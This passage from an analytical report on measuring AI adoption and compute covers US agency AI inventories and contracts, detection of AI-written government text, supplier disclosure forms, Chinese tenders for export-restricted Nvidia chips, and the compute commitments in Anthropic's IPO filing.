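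The lists' format has improved more than their content. OMB, the White House budget office, combines the lists into one file, which it began posting on the code-sharing website GitHub with the 2024 data. For 2025, some agencies, like the Trade Commission, also published separate lists of commercial AI products. These name the product, so they are much easier to match to a purchase. But Brookings found that some agencies still give their uses no permanent identifier, so a renamed entry can look like one use ending and another starting. More than 85% of the deployed uses that agencies classed as high-impact lacked some of the required risk-management information. The 2025 lists also leave out any AI that the Department of Government Efficiency deployed.

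The IRS and the SBA both accepted GAO's latest recommendations.

### Comparing a list with contracts

To compare purchases with uses, a researcher picks one agency and one year, then saves a dated copy of the inventory because agencies edit their lists after publication. The Environmental Protection Agency first released its 2025 list on 10 February 2026, and by May its *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* page offered a newer file.

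The researcher next collects the agency's contracts that were active in that year, including older ones, along with any reseller orders and cloud contracts the databases show. The researcher then matches supplier and product names to the entries. Where an entry names neither, the researcher has to rely on purpose and dates, which makes the match weaker. One contract may match ten entries, and an entry may depend on several contracts.

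Whatever is left unmatched falls into one of four groups.

| Mismatch | What it looks like | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | The agency paid for an AI tool and staff use it, but it has no entry | Evidence of use from elsewhere, and a check that the agency isn't withholding the entry |
| Purchase never put to use | A contract with no entry, or with an entry that stays in planning year after year | Payments, cancelled orders and later inventories |
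| Use without a purchase | An entry but no contract | How the agency developed the tool, and whether it came free or inside software the agency already had |
| Difference of definition | The contract database or the inventory includes something that the other's rules exclude | Whether it is research, whether it is AI at all, and whether the agency is exempt |

Outsiders will often struggle to tell whether an agency failed to record a use of AI or withheld it from the public list. Of the 126 uses on the IRS's internal list, 65 were too sensitive to publish or were exempt research, so the public could see at most 61, or 48%. By the formula for missing records, a reader who was 80% sure that the IRS used a particular tool should still be about 67% sure after failing to find it on the public list. That assumes the tool was as likely as any other to be public. A tool for criminal investigations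 is less likely to be, so its absence from the list is even weaker evidence that the IRS doesn't use it.

Many entries have no contract for innocent reasons. Brookings found that only about 1,600 entries in the 2025 inventory include how the agency developed the tool, and that contractors worked on about 63% of those. A researcher can therefore confidently expect to find contracts for roughly 1,000 entries, or 28% of the inventory. Agency staff built about 600 others in-house, and for the remaining 2,000 or so, the list doesn't show whether to expect a contract.

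Those 1,000 entries could also help estimate what share of AI purchases a search for the word "AI" finds. A researcher could draw 100 of them at random, trace the contract behind each one, and count how many contract descriptions mention AI. If 40 did, the search would find about 40% of such contracts. The estimate would apply only to civilian agencies, and to the number of contracts rather than their value. It would also be too high if officials had compiled their inventories by searching their own contracts for "AI".

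### Looking for AI in what governments publish

Inventories depend on agencies reporting their own AI use, and the agencies that most interest forecasters don't have to report it. Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026), in *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, tried a method that doesn't need the agencies' cooperation. They collected 3,068 public documents from four American and six Chinese sources and estimated how much of the text a language model had written.

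They used Pangram, a commercial program that splits a document into passages, classifies each one as human-written or AI-written, and estimates the fraction of the document that is AI-written. As a baseline, they ran it on documents from 2021, before chatbots were widely available, when that fraction should be close to zero. The scores were near zero at every source, so the program was not simply mistaking official prose for AI writing. The other documents date from 2024 to 25 April 2026.

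By 2026 the average fraction was 0.05 for the American sources and 0.07 for the Chinese ones. Four of the ten sources showed a statistically significant signal. A fraction of 0.05 could mean that AI wrote one document in twenty, a twentieth of every document, or anything in between.

The error ranges are wide. Atkinson and O'Bryan repeatedly redrew sources and documents at random from their sample and recalculated the average each time. The middle 95% of results ran from 0.01 to 0.11 for the United States and from 0.02 to 0.12 for China. The ranges overlap almost completely, so the study gives no good reason to think that Chinese officials use AI more than American ones.

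The American figure also rests on very few documents. It is an average of four sources, each counted equally. White House science office news and AI-related documents in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, showed no signal. The whole average therefore comes from *Military Review*, a US Army journal, which scored 0.10 on 35 documents published in 2026, and news from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, which scored 0.08 on 13. The range for DARPA's score is zero to 0.20.

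The ranges account for sampling error but not for mistakes by the detector. People can evade detectors by rewording text, and there is little independent evidence of how well Pangram works in Chinese. Pangram also helped fund the study. The near-zero baseline is some evidence that false alarms are rare, but it doesn't measure how much AI writing the detector misses, so the true fractions could be higher.

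The American signal came from *Military Review* and DARPA, both part of the Defense Department, which publishes no inventory. The study is therefore evidence of AI use in a part of government that the official lists don't cover.

Signs of AI-written text in *Military Review* are not evidence that the government bought AI. The officers and researchers who write for it could have used a free chatbot or paid for one themselves, and an outside author may not work for the government. The detector does not identify which model wrote a passage, so it does not point to a supplier to look for in the contract records. It would also miss AI that agencies use to analyse images or sort tax returns, because those uses leave no trace in published prose. Atkinson and O'Bryan suggest using a change in scores to decide where to search procurement records next, and the scores do not seem able to support more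 than that.

### What suppliers tell public buyers

The federal inventories don't cover American cities and counties. More than 600 public bodies, mostly state and local, belong to the GovAI Coalition, which asks AI suppliers to fill in an AI FactSheet, a form with 23 open questions about a product's function, training data and performance. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) studied 39 completed FactSheets and interviewed 19 suppliers and officials. Two researchers scored how much the answers disclosed on a scale of one to three.

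Suppliers were best at describing what their product was for, and 16 of the 39 got the top score. On training data, 22 got the lowest score, with answers such as "collected with proprietary methods". Twenty-one gave no performance results, though 18 of those named a performance measure.

Even the suppliers who gave numbers left buyers with little to check. One claimed "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". None had tested its product on publicly available data, so a city could not repeat the test or compare two products on the same questions. The coalition's review mainly checks that suppliers have completed the form, not that the answers are right. Some officials also would not have had the expertise to judge a detailed answer.

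Suppliers had reasons to be vague. The coalition publishes many of the forms in a searchable catalogue that competitors can read, and several suppliers treated the form as advertising. Suppliers may well share more in private if a buyer asks. Kuehnert and colleagues found that the form helped officials more as a way to start a conversation than as an assessment.

A FactSheet is less useful than an inventory entry for tracing purchases, because a supplier can complete one before it has sold anything. It mainly helps by naming a product and describing its intended use. A researcher can search a city's contracts and payment records for that name, which may be the only way to recognise the purchase if the invoice doesn't mention AI.

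## What do Chinese tender documents prove about purchases of restricted chips?

Chinese public bodies also publish notices of what they buy. Journalists search them mainly for AI chips that are subject to US restrictions on sales to China. The United States banned exports of Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips to China in September 2022. In October 2023 it banned the A800 and H800, slower versions that Nvidia had designed for Chinese customers. Since January 2026 it has considered exports of the newer H200 case by case. Separate restrictions apply to organisations on the Entity List, the US Commerce Department's trade blacklist, which includes several Chinese universities that do military research.

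Chinese law allows people to buy and sell all of these chips, so a university breaks no Chinese rule by naming a banned model in a public notice.

### What a Chinese state buyer publishes

A large purchase can produce up to four notices. The buyer announces its intention, calls for bids, names the winner and, in some cases, reports that the supplier has completed the order. In the six stages, the intention and the call for bids count as *announced*, the award as *contracted* and the completion notice as *delivered*. Payment rarely appears in public records.

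Award notices can be detailed. A Tsinghua University (2024) notice for network software lists the supplier and its address, the brand, model, quantity and unit price, and the five experts who judged the bids. Its official publication period was one working day. Notices often stay online longer, but saving a copy is safer.

Smaller purchases leave fewer notices. Northwestern Polytechnical University (NPU), in Xi'an, is one of the "Seven Sons of National Defence", a group of universities that serve China's defence sector. According to its general purchasing rules, *西北工业大学采购管理办法* (2025), national procurement rules apply to goods and services from 1 million yuan (about $140,000), and open tender is the national standard from 2 million. Below 1 million yuan, NPU follows its own rules.

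Under Northwestern Polytechnical University's purchasing rules, *西北工业大学货物和服务招标采购管理实施细则* (2025), a school buying research equipment for between 500,000 and 1 million yuan uses "competitive selection". It compares offers from a few suppliers and posts the result on its own website for one day. It may withhold the result if the equipment is imported and the information is sensitive. Below 500,000 yuan, the school can buy directly from a supplier, and the rules don't require a notice. Secret defence purchases follow a separate procedure.

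NPU's management school chose a supplier for two H200 cards in October 2026 at 437,350 yuan each. Because the total was 874,700 yuan, the school had to use competitive selection. It could have bought a single card without publishing anything, because the price would have been below 500,000 yuan.

Other buyers publish smaller purchases. Radio Free Asia's *US-sanctioned Jinan Supercomputing Center still gets Nvidia AI products* (2026) reports that the National Supercomputing Center in Jinan, which is also on the Entity List, announced an award of only 148,500 yuan on the national procurement website. The coverage of Chinese records therefore varies by buyer, and it is close to zero for private companies such as Alibaba, which do not have to publish tenders.

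Searching for chip names also misses some notices. According to the website Live in the Future, the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, studied tenders from late 2025 in which Chinese universities asked for "domestic chips" with 141 gigabytes of memory. No Chinese chip then in production had that much memory, according to the same account, but the H200 did. A researcher would have to search for the memory size to find those tenders, and would still not know which chip the supplier delivered.

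### What Reuters found

One of several Reuters reviews of these records, carried by The Straits Times in January 2024, covered more than 100 tenders in which state bodies bought A100s and dozens of tenders for A800s. Tsinghua had bought about 80 A100s since the 2022 ban. Most other orders were tiny, such as the Shandong Artificial Intelligence Institute's purchase of five A100s for 290,000 yuan. Two buyers, the Harbin Institute of Technology and the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China, were under US export restrictions. None of the sellers Reuters identified was Nvidia or an Nvidia-approved retailer.

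Three months later Reuters looked at servers, which are easier to trace to a manufacturer than loose chips. Its review, which The Straits Times published in April 2024, covered hundreds of tender documents. Reuters found a dozen in which ten Chinese entities had obtained restricted Nvidia chips inside servers made by Super Micro, Dell and Gigabyte. Eleven little-known Chinese retailers filled the orders between 20 November 2023 and 28 February 2024, just after Washington widened its controls. Reuters looked only at tenders with an announced winner, and acknowledged that the databases cover "only a fraction" of state purchases.

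The November 2026 review used 26 procurement and corporate records from that year. The Straits Times' *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* reports that NPU bought two H200s and rented computing capacity under five contracts. Shenzhen University bought three H100s, and Beihang University, another of the Seven Sons, bought four A800s.

These numbers don't show whether purchases rose or fell. The January 2024 review counted tenders over more than a year, while the 2026 review combined two kinds of record from ten months. Reuters did not report what share of the available notices it had searched for either review.

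### From a notice to a broken rule

To show from a notice that someone broke US export rules, a researcher has to establish that the notice is genuine, the goods arrived, the chips were not stock from before the ban, and the sale needed a licence that nobody had.

The H200 notice is very probably genuine. News Made Clear's *Blacklisted Chinese university announces deal for Nvidia AI chips* (2026) gives its title and its web address, which is on the management school's own site. The title includes the Chinese term for competitive selection, which is the procedure the university's rules prescribe at this price, and the rules require the result to be posted on the school's site. The notice also has the same kind of details as Northwestern Polytechnical University's *Announcement of Bidding Results for the Experimental Computer Procurement Project* (2025), which reports the same school's purchase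 of ordinary desktop computers.

Delivery is harder to establish, but in the January 2024 sample, many tenders required suppliers to deliver and install the chips before receiving payment, and most universities published completion notices. In December 2023, Chongqing University requested one "brand new" A100, and a notice showed that it had arrived in January. For purchases like this, the documents prove delivery, provided the buyer checked the contents.

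The evidence is weaker for NPU's H200s. EconoTimes' *Chinese University on U.S. Entity List Names Supplier for Two Nvidia H200* (2026) notes that the tender result doesn't show whether the cards were delivered or where they came from. Reuters reported that the university "bought" the chips, but an award shows only that it chose a supplier and a price. Chinese law requires procurement agencies to check that a supplier can fill the order before announcing it as the winner, which makes delivery more likely. But a buyer that pays only on delivery loses little if the supplier it chose fails to find the chips. Under Xi'an Jiaotong University's *【西安交通大学国家人工智能产教融合创新平台人工智能算力集群】采购需求*, its published requirements for an AI cluster costing up to 27 million yuan, the university pays the full price after it has installed, tested and accepted the equipment.

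Most of the military records cover only the stages before a contract is awarded. Reuters found an army unit in Wuxi seeking three A100s and one H100, but could not learn who won the bids because the Chinese armed forces often black out parts of their tenders. According to Tom's Hardware, The New York Times found about 500 cases of military units seeking Nvidia hardware among 3,800 procurement records from 2019 to 2025. Burgiss (2025), in *China's Procurement of Restricted NVIDIA AI Chips*, cites two notices in which the logistics department of China's Central Military Commission announced that it intended to buy H100 servers. He then describes the armed forces as having procured restricted chips, which the two notices do not prove. His employer, Exovera, sells access to the records.

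The model name in a tender notice can show whether the chips could be stock from before the export controls. Notices usually give no serial number or manufacturing date, but the model limits how old the chips can be. Nvidia sold A100s to China until September 2022 and A800s until October 2023, so a Chinese dealer could have imported either legally and sold it years later. Nvidia announced the H200 in November 2023, after the US had issued the controls that covered it, so no H200 in China could have been imported before they applied.

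The model name in a tender document does not always show whether a chip is restricted. Jinan's award lists "RTX5090" and "DGXSpark", with the quantity given as "one batch". The US bans the standard RTX 5090 graphics card from China, but Nvidia also makes versions for the Chinese market, and Radio Free Asia could not tell which one the centre had ordered.

Selling even old stock may be unlawful if the buyer is on the Entity List, because US rules also require a licence to transfer controlled goods to a listed organisation within China. A dealer who imported an A100 legally in 2021 would still have needed a licence to sell it to the Harbin Institute of Technology in 2023. The same rule applies to selling the Jinan centre either version of the RTX 5090.

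By default, the Commerce Department refuses licences for exports to NPU. Exporters can't use the case-by-case review for H200s either, because they must certify that no party under the Entity List rules is involved. If genuine H200s reached the university, somebody very probably broke a US rule, but the notice does not show who. It could have been the exporter, a middleman or the Chinese shop that won the order.

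| | One A100, Chongqing University | Two H200s, NPU | H200 servers rented by NPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice genuine? | Very probably | Very probably | Very probably |
| Delivered? | Yes, by a completion notice | Not shown | Not shown |
| Made after the ban? | Not shown | Yes | Yes, but the chips may not be in China |
| Export rule broken? | Not shown | Very probably, if the cards arrived | Depends on where the server is |

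### How good are the companies' replies?

Nvidia told Reuters in 2024 that the tenders specified products that companies had exported and sold widely before the restrictions, and that they were "a negligible fraction" of its worldwide sales. Super Micro described the machines as older or general-purpose servers that were available in China before the controls, and said it did not recognise the winning suppliers as customers. Dell said it had found no evidence that it shipped such machines to the buyers. Gigabyte said it complied with Taiwanese laws and international regulations, but did not answer later questions about the tenders.

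Old stock is a reasonable explanation for much of what Reuters found in 2024. The sales it traced in April of that year took place within about three months of the wider controls, so dealers could easily still have had servers in stock, and Reuters could not rule this out. The explanation is less plausible for later sales and fails for the H200. The Standard's *Chinese universities with military links bought Super Micro servers with restricted AI*, a Reuters report from March 2026, describes Beihang buying a Super Micro workstation with four A100s, three and a half years after the ban on that chip. The A100s could have been second-hand, but Beihang is on the Entity List, so even a second-hand sale would have needed a licence.

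The recorded purchases are small in total, but that proves little about the size of the whole trade. If the databases contain only a fraction of state purchases and almost none by private companies, a researcher would find a small total whether the trade was small or large. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people associated with Super Micro, including its co-founder, with helping to smuggle at least $2.5 billion of American AI technology to China. Super Micro says it was the victim, and the charges remain allegations, but the alleged sum is about 20,000 times the price of NPU's two cards.

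It is also hard to draw conclusions from whether a seller has an official link to Nvidia. The Wire China's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA* (2026) found that at least 23 of the more than 120 Chinese companies Nvidia lists as partners had won bids since 2022 from Entity List organisations and other military-linked buyers. It did not show that all of these contracts included Nvidia products. Nvidia replied that any company may join its partner network, and that membership doesn't mean Nvidia supplies the company. That is a fair point, but it also means that a buyer or regulator can learn very little from partner status about where a seller gets its chips.

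### Why rented chips are harder to judge

Four of NPU's five rental contracts covered servers with eight chips each: two with H200s, one with A100s and one with A800s. The cybersecurity school awarded the two H200 contracts in January 2026, and they ran for seven months at 441,700 and 441,000 yuan. In April another institute paid 375,000 yuan for computing services that required at least 24 A100s.

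The price of a contract is a poor guide to the number of chips. The management school paid almost exactly as much for one H200 as the cybersecurity school paid to use eight for seven months. The cybersecurity school's 441,700 yuan works out at about 10.8 yuan per chip-hour if the server ran around the clock. That is close to the 10 yuan per chip-hour for H800s in an award by the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences, so the contract looks like an ordinary commercial rental.

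Some contracts specify an amount of usage rather than a number of chips. Burgiss cites one in which Huazhong University of Science and Technology bought 43 "unit months" of H800 time over two years. That averages fewer than two units in constant use, and the same hardware could serve other customers when the university wasn't using it. Adding up the chips in different rental contracts could therefore count some of them twice.

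The supplier's server may not be in China. The records that Reuters reviewed contain little information about where the rented machines were or how the suppliers got them, and whether a rule was broken depends on those facts. Licences probably don't explain the January contracts, because the case-by-case route opened only that month and Reuters still knew of no confirmed H200 sales to China in March. If the servers were in China, somebody had probably smuggled the chips in. If they were in another country, the university may have used them over the internet. *Nvidia's AI chips sought by Chinese labs with ties to military*, a Bloomberg investigation in The Straits Times, reports that some US national security officials regard the treatment of chips hosted outside China as a massive flaw in the rules.

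The January 2026 licensing rule is meant to close part of this gap by requiring exporters to have safeguards that stop blacklisted and military users from accessing the licensed chips remotely. A tender document cannot show whether those safeguards work, because it names the company selling the computing time but seldom the machine's owner.

The meaning of rental records also depends on which notice a journalist finds. In June 2026 Bloomberg reported that NPU's cybersecurity school was seeking to rent H200s, and it was unclear whether any university had succeeded. Five months later Reuters reported the school's two awards from January. If Bloomberg had found the calls for bids for the same contracts, the two reports are consistent and differ only in the stage of the tender they describe.

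### How much computing do the records contain?

The deals Reuters gave numbers for in November 2026 total 20 chips bought and at least 56 rented, counting H200s, H100s, A100s and A800s together. In its January 2024 report, Reuters cited an estimate by the research firm TrendForce that a model like OpenAI's GPT would need more than 30,000 A100s. The 76 chips are about one four-hundredth of that, though the estimate is old. Colossus 1, the data centre that Anthropic agreed to rent, has the computing speed of about 300,000 H100s.

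A purchase request from Zhejiang Normal University covers 30 workstations with eight RTX 5090s each, or 240 cards, for 7.2 million yuan. That is three times as many chips as in the November count, but the request is a department's application for money, made before any supplier had bid, so the actual purchase may have been smaller.

Small numbers of chips can still matter for military research. Michael Deng of Bloomberg Economics told Bloomberg that a server with eight H200s is enough to adapt an openly available Chinese model for cyber operations or autonomous weapons. Tender documents can't show whether Chinese laboratories have done so. Several blacklisted institutions do state on their websites that they use older Nvidia chips, which is evidence of use that the procurement databases don't provide.

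Tender records give only a very low minimum for China's total computing capacity. Private companies do most of the country's large-scale AI training, and the databases omit almost all of their purchases. Nobody has estimated what share of purchases the records cover, so they can't be scaled up to a national figure. Estimates of the national total have to come from other sources, such as suppliers' revenue.

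The lack of notices is, however, reasonable evidence that civilian public universities have not openly bought clusters as large as 30,000 A100s. At the price the Shandong institute paid, that many would cost about 1.7 billion yuan, hundreds of times the national threshold above which open tender is standard. A university could not easily make such a purchase without publishing notices unless it used the secret defence procedure, though it could much more easily buy a single card unnoticed. The lack of notices is no evidence about purchases by companies or the armed forces.

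Prices may be the most useful figures for a forecaster, because award notices often give them per unit. The Shandong institute paid 58,000 yuan for each A100 in December 2023, while two buyers in 2026 paid 80,800 and 86,000 yuan, which is 39% and 48% more. Such increases for an ageing chip suggest that supply in China is tight, but Nvidia made the A100 with either 40 or 80 gigabytes of memory, so a researcher would first have to check that the notices list the same version.

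## What do securities filings show about developers' compute purchases?

Procurement databases omit most of what AI companies buy for themselves, but securities filings can show some of it. Anthropic's registration statement, or S-1, is free to read on EDGAR, the database of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Anthropic submitted a confidential draft on 1 June 2026 and announced this without giving any figures (Anthropic, 2026). It filed publicly on 26 October and amended the filing on 2 and 10 November.

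The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November and that trading began the next day. The sale raised $81.3 billion, and *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) reports that it was the largest IPO ever. About $79.4 billion of that went to Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Six companies that make chips or rent out computing capacity (AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC) bought another $26 billion of shares privately.

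### What a company must disclose

Most of the useful information about purchases is in two parts of an S-1. The notes to the financial statements cover large purchase contracts that the company can't cancel, and leases that it has signed but that haven't started. In the "management's discussion", executives must describe the large payments they know the company will have to make, including their type and rough timing.

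The company must also describe its main risks. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) reports 88 of them over 93 pages. They include chip shortages and delays in connecting data centres to power, either of which could make compute bought under a signed contract arrive late.

Auditors check the annual financial statements but not management's discussion or the list of risks. Anthropic's audited accounts end in December 2025, so all the 2026 figures in its S-1 are unaudited.

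US accounting rules require a company to report when a single customer provides at least 10% of its revenue, but the company need not name the customer. Anthropic did name its main sales channels, disclosing that 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, Mint reports. Those companies also rent computing capacity to Anthropic, so a researcher who finds a payment between Anthropic and one of them has to check its direction.

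An early S-1 can have blanks, which the company fills in before the sale. Anthropic left the total of its compute commitments blank and filled it in a week later; IBTimes UK had wrongly described the missing figure as redacted. Some readers suspected Anthropic of hiding its third-quarter results. Mowshowitz (2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*) replied that 26 days was too short to prepare them to the required standard and predicted that the next amendment would include them, which it did.

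A company that attaches a contract to its filing can black out terms that it keeps private and that would not matter to investors, and these redactions are usually permanent. Prices per chip-hour, which a forecaster would most like to see, are obvious candidates for redaction.

After listing, a company files a report for each of the first three quarters of its financial year, then an annual report. Auditors review the quarterly accounts, which is a lighter check than an audit. Anthropic's 2026 annual report should be due by the end of March 2027 and will contain the first audited figures for its recent compute spending.

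### Who is liable for a false figure

Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue if a registration statement, when it took effect, contained an important false figure or left out a fact needed to keep it from being misleading. The company is liable even for an honest mistake. Its directors, its auditors and the banks that sold the shares can avoid liability by showing that they took reasonable care. Anyone who deliberately lies in the statement can go to prison.

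Anthropic has a strong reason to list all its commitments, because investors could sue if it left out a large one. The list is weaker evidence that the capacity will arrive, since a supplier delivering a year late would not make the original figure false.

Companies are less legally accountable for estimates than for statements of fact. A company that expects to buy $150 billion of capacity and buys half that has not necessarily misled anyone, provided it believed the estimate and had a reasonable basis for it. Investors who sue over a quarterly report normally have to prove that the company lied or was reckless, not just that a number was wrong.

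Drafts are weaker still, because the Act applies to the version in effect when the company sells its shares. The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed eight days before pricing, still has the standard notice delaying its effective date. Press reports based on earlier drafts therefore used numbers that Anthropic could still change.

### What Anthropic had spent

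Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expenses were $2.33 billion in the first half of 2025 and $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) gives roughly $18.8 billion for the first nine months of 2026. That leaves about $9.9 billion for the third quarter, more than in the first half.

A second calculation gives the same quarterly figure. Compute spending was 58% of third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion, or $9.8 billion. Both calculations use Anthropic's own numbers, so the match shows only that journalists copied them correctly.

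Anthropic records compute expenses as the capacity becomes available to it, not necessarily when it pays, so these figures are closest to the *delivered* stage. They include capacity that sat idle.

### Minimums, ceilings, leases and estimates

Anthropic has also signed contracts for far more compute than it has received, and their headline amounts mean different things.

Anthropic's contract with Amazon requires it to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud between May 2026 and April 2036, and to pay the difference if it spends less. Anthropic can end the contract only if Amazon seriously breaches it and fails to fix the breach. Anthropic's contracts with Google and Microsoft have similar terms.

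Journalists sometimes misreport a minimum purchase commitment as a maximum. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026) reported that Anthropic expected to spend "up to $114.5 billion" with Google, but the contract required at least that much.

Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX, which now owns xAI's data centres, run into 2029 and have a ceiling of $120.5 billion. Anthropic expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which should happen in December 2026. Either side can leave on 90 days' notice after initial periods that end in January and March 2027.

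If Anthropic gave notice at the end of March and stopped paying at the end of June, it would have paid the full rate for seven months, or $21.7 billion, plus smaller amounts from May 2026 onwards. Even 14 months at the full rate would cost only $43.4 billion. Anthropic therefore can't avoid paying roughly 18% to 36% of the ceiling. SpaceX can also end the agreement, so Anthropic can't count on keeping the capacity.

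Other suppliers' contracts depend on delivery. Nscale, a cloud company, can bill up to $44.6 billion, but only as Anthropic accepts each part of the capacity. Lambda, another cloud company, has a contract worth about $41.3 billion, but either party can end $34.9 billion of it if Lambda fails to secure a building in time.

The largest item is about $161.2 billion of rent on Anthropic's five-year equipment leases from Broadcom, which makes Google's AI chips, known as TPUs. Anthropic can't cancel these leases unless one side defaults. This figure excludes interest, so the cash cost will be higher. At an illustrative rate of 6% a year, five equal annual payments would total about $191 billion.

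Leasing also makes it harder to tell who bought the chips. According to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* (2026), banks and the investment firm Blackstone are financing a new company that will buy $63 billion of Broadcom chips and networking equipment and lease it to Anthropic. Adding the new company's purchases to Anthropic's leases would count that equipment twice, as with Colossus 1.

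Anthropic also gave estimates for capacity without a fixed price. It expects $125–150 billion of TPU capacity from Google and others between 2028 and 2031, and more than $20 billion of hardware from AMD.

### Why the published totals differ

Journalists reported six totals for Anthropic's commitments between late September and mid-November. The totals rose as Anthropic signed more contracts, but they also differed because journalists counted different things.

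| Total | Source and date | What it includes | What might never be spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| $518 billion | Reuters, from a draft, 29 September | Six partners, mixing minimums, leases, a ceiling and an estimate | $104.5 billion |
| Over $600 billion | Wall Street Journal, from a later draft, 20 October | Probably cloud contracts and Broadcom leases | Not reported |
| $542–567 billion | Fortune, from the S-1 of 26 October | $417 billion of agreements plus the TPU estimate | At least the $125–150 billion estimate |
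| Up to $807 billion | MarketWatch, 26 October | Nine arrangements, with the TPU estimate at its highest | About $325 billion |
| $895.4 billion | Anthropic, 2 November | Purchase commitments and leases, without the estimates | $213.8 billion |
| $900.9 billion | Anthropic, 10 November | The same | Probably similar |

CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, a Reuters report, breaks the September total into $111.1 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon, $31.4 billion for Microsoft, $161.2 billion for Broadcom, up to $84.5 billion for xAI and over $20 billion for AMD, which add up to $518.2 billion. The first four come to $413.7 billion, or 80%, which matches the share that Anthropic described as non-cancellable or payable regardless of use and is the firm minimum. Reuters wrote that Anthropic expected to spend "at least" $518 billion, but that total includes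 the maximum for xAI.

The Wall Street Journal's figure is harder to trace. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic's Updated S-1* (2026), an opinionated summary of the Journal's report, puts it at over $600 billion, plus up to $150 billion that Anthropic was still negotiating. Cloud computing makes up roughly $450 billion of the total, according to the summary. Adding the Broadcom leases gives $611 billion, which may explain the total. The $150 billion may be the TPU capacity that Anthropic later estimated at $125–150 billion.

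UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* (2026), which summarises Fortune's article, dates the $417 billion of agreements in Fortune's range to 31 December 2025. That date is very unlikely to be right, because Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic's minimum purchase commitments, which exclude equipment leases, were about $55 billion at that date and $265.6 billion by the end of June 2026.

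Fortune's $417 billion total is also $220 billion less than the combined value of the seven largest contracts in the same S-1, possibly because it covers only leases. UA.News describes agreements that start in 2026 and 2027 and last from one to 20 years, which sounds like the required note on leases that a company has signed but that have not started. If the total does cover only leases, it leaves out the minimum payments owed to cloud companies.

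MarketWatch's $807 billion figure matches the top of Tom's Hardware's range, so the two probably added the same items. The seven contracts total $637 billion, AMD adds $20 billion, and the TPU estimate adds $125–150 billion. Excluding the SpaceX ceiling, the conditional part of Lambda's contract, the AMD amount and the TPU estimate, the total is about $482 billion.

Anthropic's own total of $895.4 billion covers very different things from the $807 billion figure. Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026) notes that Anthropic's total excludes the TPU estimate. The fairer comparison is therefore with the $637 billion for the seven contracts, a difference of $258 billion. Google's minimum had risen by $6.8 billion, to $121.3 billion. The other $252 billion or so must come from contracts that Anthropic did not describe individually, assuming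 that its total includes the SpaceX and Nscale contracts at their ceilings.

Those contracts are probably long leases on data centres. The last of the seven contracts ends in April 2036, but Anthropic's commitments run until 2045. Anthropic has also begun leasing capacity directly from companies that provide buildings and power, under a programme called Anthropic Direct.

*Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing*, an Associated Press report published by Boston 25 News, described the whole $895.4 billion as money Anthropic "has committed to spend". But $213.8 billion of it is subject to termination rights or to conditions such as financing and regulatory approval, leaving about $682 billion (76%) that is not.

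The 10 November amendment raised the total by $5.5 billion. Mint adds that another $150–175 billion has no fixed dollar commitment, which probably covers the TPU estimate and AMD. Including that amount, the total passes $1 trillion.

### How the choice of figure changes the answer

A forecaster who wants to know how much compute Anthropic is buying could use any of these figures.

| Measure | Amount |
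|---|---|
| Commitments, leases and purchases without a fixed price | $1.05–1.08 trillion |
| Commitments and leases | $900.9 billion |
| The same, without the conditional or cancellable part (2 November) | About $682 billion |
| Expected before the end of 2030 | $451.6 billion |
| Due in the year to September 2027 | $70.7 billion |
| Spent in the nine months to September 2026 | $18.8 billion |

The largest figure is about 57 times the smallest. The $70.7 billion figure is the most useful for forecasting the next year or two because it has a date. It is 1.8 times what Anthropic would spend in a year at its third-quarter rate. Actual spending could be higher, because Anthropic also buys short-term capacity when demand exceeds what it has under contract. Infobae puts those purchases at $5 billion.

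The $451.6 billion figure in EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) is less useful because it covers more than four years and suppliers may deliver late. Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, so its ability to pay the later bills depends on future revenue and fundraising.

### What the filing leaves out

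Anthropic did not disclose how many chips it uses or how many gigawatts they draw. It runs Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs, and Nvidia and AMD processors, but gave no breakdown. Its $110 billion minimum commitment to Amazon covers cloud spending of any kind, so not all of it has to go on AI chips.

The accounts also don't separate the cost of training models from the cost of serving customers, but they allow a rough estimate. Anthropic's cost of revenue, which is mostly the cost of running Claude for paying customers, was $2.38 billion in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware estimated that free users cost at most another $640 million. That leaves between $5.93 billion and $6.57 billion, or 66% to 73% of compute spending, for training, research and internal use. Anthropic uses the same chips for all these jobs and does not disclose how it divides the cost, so a change in its accounting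 method could move the range. The accounts also don't show how much was spent on any one model, which is needed to estimate training compute.

Even this rough division was a big improvement on what outsiders had. Before the S-1 became public, PitchBook (2026), a company that sells financial data, estimated Anthropic's second-quarter gross margin at about 44%. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers. Tom's Hardware used the filing to calculate a margin of 85% for the first half of the year. Subtracting all compute costs, including research, from second-quarter revenue leaves 52%. PitchBook may have defined gross margin differently, but it seems to have counted a lot of research compute as a cost of serving customers.

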